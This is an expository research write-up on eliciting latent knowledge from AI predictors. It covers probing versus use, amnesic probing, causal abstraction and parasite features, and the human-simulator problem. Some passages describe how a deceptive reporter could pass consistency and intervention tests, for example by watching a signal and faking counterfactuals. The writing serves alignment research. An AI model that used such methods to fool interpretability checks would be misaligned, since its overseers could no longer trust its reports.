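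The training answers do little to favor translation. In LatentQA, a language model that can see the control prompt writes them. Before an autoencoder's main training, its verbalizer learns to reproduce summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the text and had to guess what a language model reading it would be thinking. These summaries depend only on the observations, as a human labeller's answers do, so a verbalizer could match them by recovering the text and making the same guesses. The later reconstruction stage has no such labels, so it has more chance of bringing out something other than such guesses.

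Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that an expressive verbalizer could infer more than an activation encodes and describe structure that isn't there. They suspect that reading one activation at a time limits this risk, because the verbalizer has less to reason from than a model that sees the whole text. Several ELK prize entries also restricted the reporter's input.

None of these experiments has shown a human simulator in ARC's full sense. The nearest case is the verbalizer that guessed people's countries from their names and kept those guesses even when the target had learned otherwise. A person who saw only the names would make similar guesses, but nobody compared the verbalizer's mistakes with those people make.

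The recovered secrets are evidence that the reporter isn't only simulating a human reader, because a person who reads a refusal to name the word can't tell what the word is. But that person is aware of not knowing, whereas the camera in the SmartVault leaves people confident in a false belief. A reporter that names hidden words might still repeat that belief. Experimenters could test this by applying the control for human simulation to texts that mislead readers about something the target model has worked out correctly.

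## Does the model use what the reporter reads?

If an Activation Oracle correctly names a secret word without guessing, the target model's activations must contain some information about that word. But the target model may not use that information. This matters for ELK because ARC's idea of what a predictor knows depends partly on what information the predictor uses.

Three claims about a fact $Z$ and a network's state are easy to confuse:

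- The fact is present if some function of the state, however complicated, recovers information about $Z$.
- The fact is easy to extract if a restricted class of probes can recover that information, which is what usable information measures.
- The network uses the fact if its output gets worse without it.

To put a number on use, let $h$ be the state, $c$ the rest of the network, $y$ the correct output, and $h^{\neg Z}$ the state after someone has removed the information about $Z$. Use is then the rise in loss:

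$$U(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(c(h^{\neg Z}),y\big)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(c(h),y\big)\big].$$

A network can use a fact that no small probe can extract. In ARC's worst case, the predictor relies on the fact that a robbery happened but represents it in terms that no person would recognize. Probing experiments have found properties that a small probe extracts easily but the network hardly uses.

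### What ARC counts as knowledge

Christiano and colleagues list several informal criteria for saying that a model knows the better answer to a question. They don't consider any of them necessary, but they regard a case that clearly meets them all as strong evidence that the model knows. Some criteria concern the question, which must be about something definite in the world, with effects that people roughly understand. The others concern whether the model uses the fact in question. The best output must depend on the fact, and a feature of the model's computation must lower the loss by tracking it. That feature must also help on the input in dispute, so that the model's output scores better in the actual world than it would if the other answer were true.

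That last criterion can be applied to the SmartVault, though this step is an inference. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and shows the camera a perfect fake picture of it on its pedestal. If the diamond had stayed on the pedestal behind the picture, the camera would have recorded the same video, so the predictor's loss would have been the same. Without the fake picture, the camera would have recorded an empty pedestal, and the predicted video would have been badly wrong. The criterion therefore gives a clearer case for saying that the predictor knows about the fake picture than for saying that it knows where the diamond is. Knowing about the picture may be enough, because people could reject any plan for which the reporter answers that the video does not show the real room.

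A reporter can also give true answers by reading a feature that the predictor never uses. Training doesn't keep such a feature accurate, because its errors don't raise the predictor's loss as errors in a used feature would. The feature may track the diamond on easy cases by accident and stop doing so on hard ones.

### Properties that the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks encode properties that don't help with their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one training set, they kept only pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense, so tense never varied and couldn't help with the task. They made similar sets with only singular subjects or only singular objects, and compared each with ordinary data of the same size.

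They then tested whether a probe with one hidden layer of 200 units could detect the property in the trained networks. The probe's training and test sentences used different words to reveal the property, so memorizing words could not help. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent for one design of the trained network, which averages its states over the sentence. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

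| Property | Pretrained word vectors: ordinary data | Property held constant | Random word vectors: ordinary data | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell sharply when training started from random vectors. Even with random vectors, the probe beat chance by the same margin on both kinds of data. The rule for sorting sentences agreed with the probing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the restricted sets probably still contained some exceptions.

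An artificial task avoids that problem. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and the experimenters randomly inserted a *c* into half of the strings. The *c* was noise, yet a probe could detect it well above chance.

Ravichander and colleagues tried probes with one and two hidden layers of 10 to 1,000 units. All of them found information that the network being probed didn't need for its main task, and the larger probes were not consistently more accurate. Shrinking the network reduced this information without much change in its accuracy on the main task. ARC can't count on shrinking the predictor, because a solution to ELK has to leave it about as good at its own task as before.

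### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, measured use directly. They trained a linear probe for a property on BERT's final states and then projected the states so that the probe's weights $W$ no longer responded to them:

$$WPh=0,$$

where $P$ is the projection. They trained a new probe on what remained, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no linear probe did more than one point better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they gave the altered states to BERT's output layer and checked how often it still predicted the right word.

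Any damage to the states might hurt BERT, so they also removed the same number of random directions. All the scores are percentages:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Word prediction: intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
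| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe finds the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information from the model's representations doesn't hurt word prediction at all. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowers word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, far more than removing random directions does. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word-prediction accuracy, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

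The result for dependency labels is weaker than it looks, because BERT's states have only 768 dimensions and removing any 738 of them destroys nearly all the information in them. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct labels again and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to only 73.8%, so the procedure had removed more than the labels. The same steps brought accuracy to 97.3% for the 12 part-of-speech tags.

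BERT also appears to use phrase boundaries more when predicting hidden words, the task it was trained for. Removing information about phrase starts lowered its accuracy on hidden words from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing information about phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may also have used the boundaries in earlier layers.

Probe capacity limits this method too, because a property counts as removed once linear probes can't predict it. The rest of the network may still use information that the procedure left behind if it can read the property from nonlinear combinations of features. Removing everything that any probe could use to predict a word's tag would remove too much, since the tag depends on the sentence and the procedure would have to delete part of the sentence.

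The method would not distinguish ARC's two reporters either. A reporter passes if the predictor's forecasts get worse when researchers remove what the reporter reads. The direct translator passes if it reads features that the predictor uses. The human simulator also passes, because it reads the predicted video, and removing that ruins the forecast. A reporter that reads what a guard believes passes too, if the predictor needs that belief to forecast what the guard will do on camera.

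### Changing the predictor's state through the reporter

Abram Demski won one of the ELK prizes for a proposal that goes beyond removal and uses the reporter to change particular facts. As the Alignment Research Center describes it, the procedure works like this:

1. People question the reporter about one case, then pick a question $Q$ and a different answer $A$ to it.
2. An algorithm finds the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter answer $A$.
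3. The predictor recomputes everything that depends on the changed variables.
4. The reporter answers other questions from the new state, and people judge whether the answers fit together.

For example, people might ask what would have happened if the vault door had stayed shut. With a direct translator, the algorithm changes the predictor's variables for the door. The predictor then works out that the robber stays outside, and the reporter's other answers change to match. The human simulator looks only at the observations, so the smallest change might be a few pixels that make the door look shut. The final video is the last thing the predictor computes, so nothing else changes, and the footage still shows a robber inside with the diamond. People would find those answers implausible. (The door is an invented case.)

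The test works best if each answer depends on a fixed set of variables, but a predictor may not store its facts in fixed places. If it doesn't, a bad reporter can fake the intervention. In the Center's counterexample, the reporter monitors one fixed part of the predictor's computation, called the signal. While the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a person. If someone has altered the signal, the reporter treats the alteration as a coded description of the counterfactual, and answers as a person would after seeing the observations and imagining that counterfactual.

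Altering the signal is then the smallest change that produces the answer $A$, so the algorithm selects it. Selecting one of a thousand counterfactuals takes about 10 bits, whereas actually keeping the door shut might require changes to millions of variables. The answers are consistent with each other because they all come from a person's idea of what would follow. The decoder makes this reporter more complex than a plain human simulator, but the reporter can still be simpler than a direct translator.

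### With enough capacity, a map can fit any network

Sutter and colleagues used a similar test, causal abstraction, when they swapped values between sentences in the Pythia models. An invertible function $\phi$, called an alignment map, converts the network's state into new coordinates so that one block of them holds the value of one variable in the algorithm. Researchers copy that block from one input's state to another's, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network. Accuracy is the share of swaps after which the output matches the algorithm's.

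Sutter and colleagues prove that some alignment map passes this test perfectly for any network and any algorithm, on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
2. No two inputs give the same state in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
4. The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to line up with the algorithm's steps.
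5. The network solves the task, so its outputs match the algorithm's when nobody intervenes.

The result covers swaps of values that real inputs can produce. Roughly, it holds because a map of unlimited complexity can act as a lookup table. Since different inputs produce distinct states, the map can identify the input from its state, and the third assumption lets it send each swapped combination to a state that yields the required output. Hewitt and Liang make a similar argument about lossless representations, but their probe only has to read the state, while an alignment map also has to write to it.

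The experiments went further than the theorem, because flexible maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. In one task, the network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors match, meaning that the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. On a small network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the trained network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network keeps the intermediate results. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

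In the Pythia experiments on identifying who receives something in a sentence, non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. Those maps worked on new sentences with names seen in training, but accuracy was low on sentences with names absent from training, so the maps had learned something about particular names rather than a general variable.

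The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training may not find it. For an algorithm that copies the first vector, even the non-linear maps stayed near 50%, probably because they were still too small. Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes its features linearly. Their linear maps followed the model's own progress most closely, but the researchers could not give a formal reason for trusting these maps, some of which scored higher than the model did on the task.

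Philosophers faced this difficulty before neural networks were common. On early accounts, a physical system carried out a computation if some mapping matched its states to the computation's steps. Critics objected that this made such claims nearly trivial. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, warn that with loose rules for mappings, we would attribute too many representations to a network. They argue that generalization and prediction are the most useful guides to which mappings to accept. This standard would reject the map that failed on new names.

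### Linear maps can also mislead

Restricting the map's capacity doesn't remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the output. A linear map can still make gender appear to control the choice of verb.

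Invented numbers show how. Let $n$ be the model's number feature, so that it writes "are" when $n$ is positive, and let $g$ be the extra neuron. "The man" gives $(n,g)=(-1,-2)$ and "the woman" gives $(-1,2)$, so the model writes "is" for both. The map uses the coordinates

$$u=\frac{n+g}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{n-g}{\sqrt2}.$$

Copying $u$ from "the woman" into "the man" leaves $u=v=1/\sqrt2$. Converting back gives $n=1$ and $g=0$, so the model writes "are". The swap has turned a difference in gender into a change in number, although the model has no path from gender to number.

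Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful interpretation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that such a match does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

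A reporter that read the extra neuron would still report the subject's gender correctly. The mistake is to claim that the model uses gender to choose the verb. Causal tests can therefore be wrong about what the model uses even when the reporter's answers are true.

### What this means for a translator

The theorem can be applied to ELK by treating the human Bayes net as the algorithm and the translation as the alignment map. This is an inference, and it depends on the five assumptions holding for the predictor. If they hold, then on easy cases, where people can forecast the video themselves, a flexible enough map could make the predictor appear to share human concepts whether or not it does, so passing the causal test would be no evidence that the map translates anything.

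The undetectable robberies violate the fifth assumption. People can't follow the actions, so their model forecasts a different video than the predictor does, and no map can make the two agree exactly. A direct translator would also fail an exact test there, so failing it would not show that a reporter was simulating people.

A control like Hewitt and Liang's could measure how much the map itself contributes to the score. Researchers would fit the same class of maps to an algorithm that the network can't be running, such as one in which gender determines the verb's number, and compare the scores. A high score on the false algorithm would show that maps in this class can score well even when the network doesn't run the algorithm. Like selectivity, the comparison would not show whether a particular map is right.

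Christiano and colleagues propose examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, as well as whether they are. Suppose one neuron represents that the diamond is in the room after 10 minutes, another represents the same for 11 minutes, and a large weight connects them. That weight is a short explanation of why the reporter's answers about the two times agree. For a human simulator, the explanation has to include the predicted observations and the human model. Training could favor reporters with simpler explanations, or explanations that depend on facts about the predictor rather than the reporter's own reasoning. The second preference would penalize the reporter that watches a signal, because its answers agree only because of its own decoder. In 2021 this was probably the approach that excited them most, but they had no precise definition of such an explanation and no settled way to use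 one in training.
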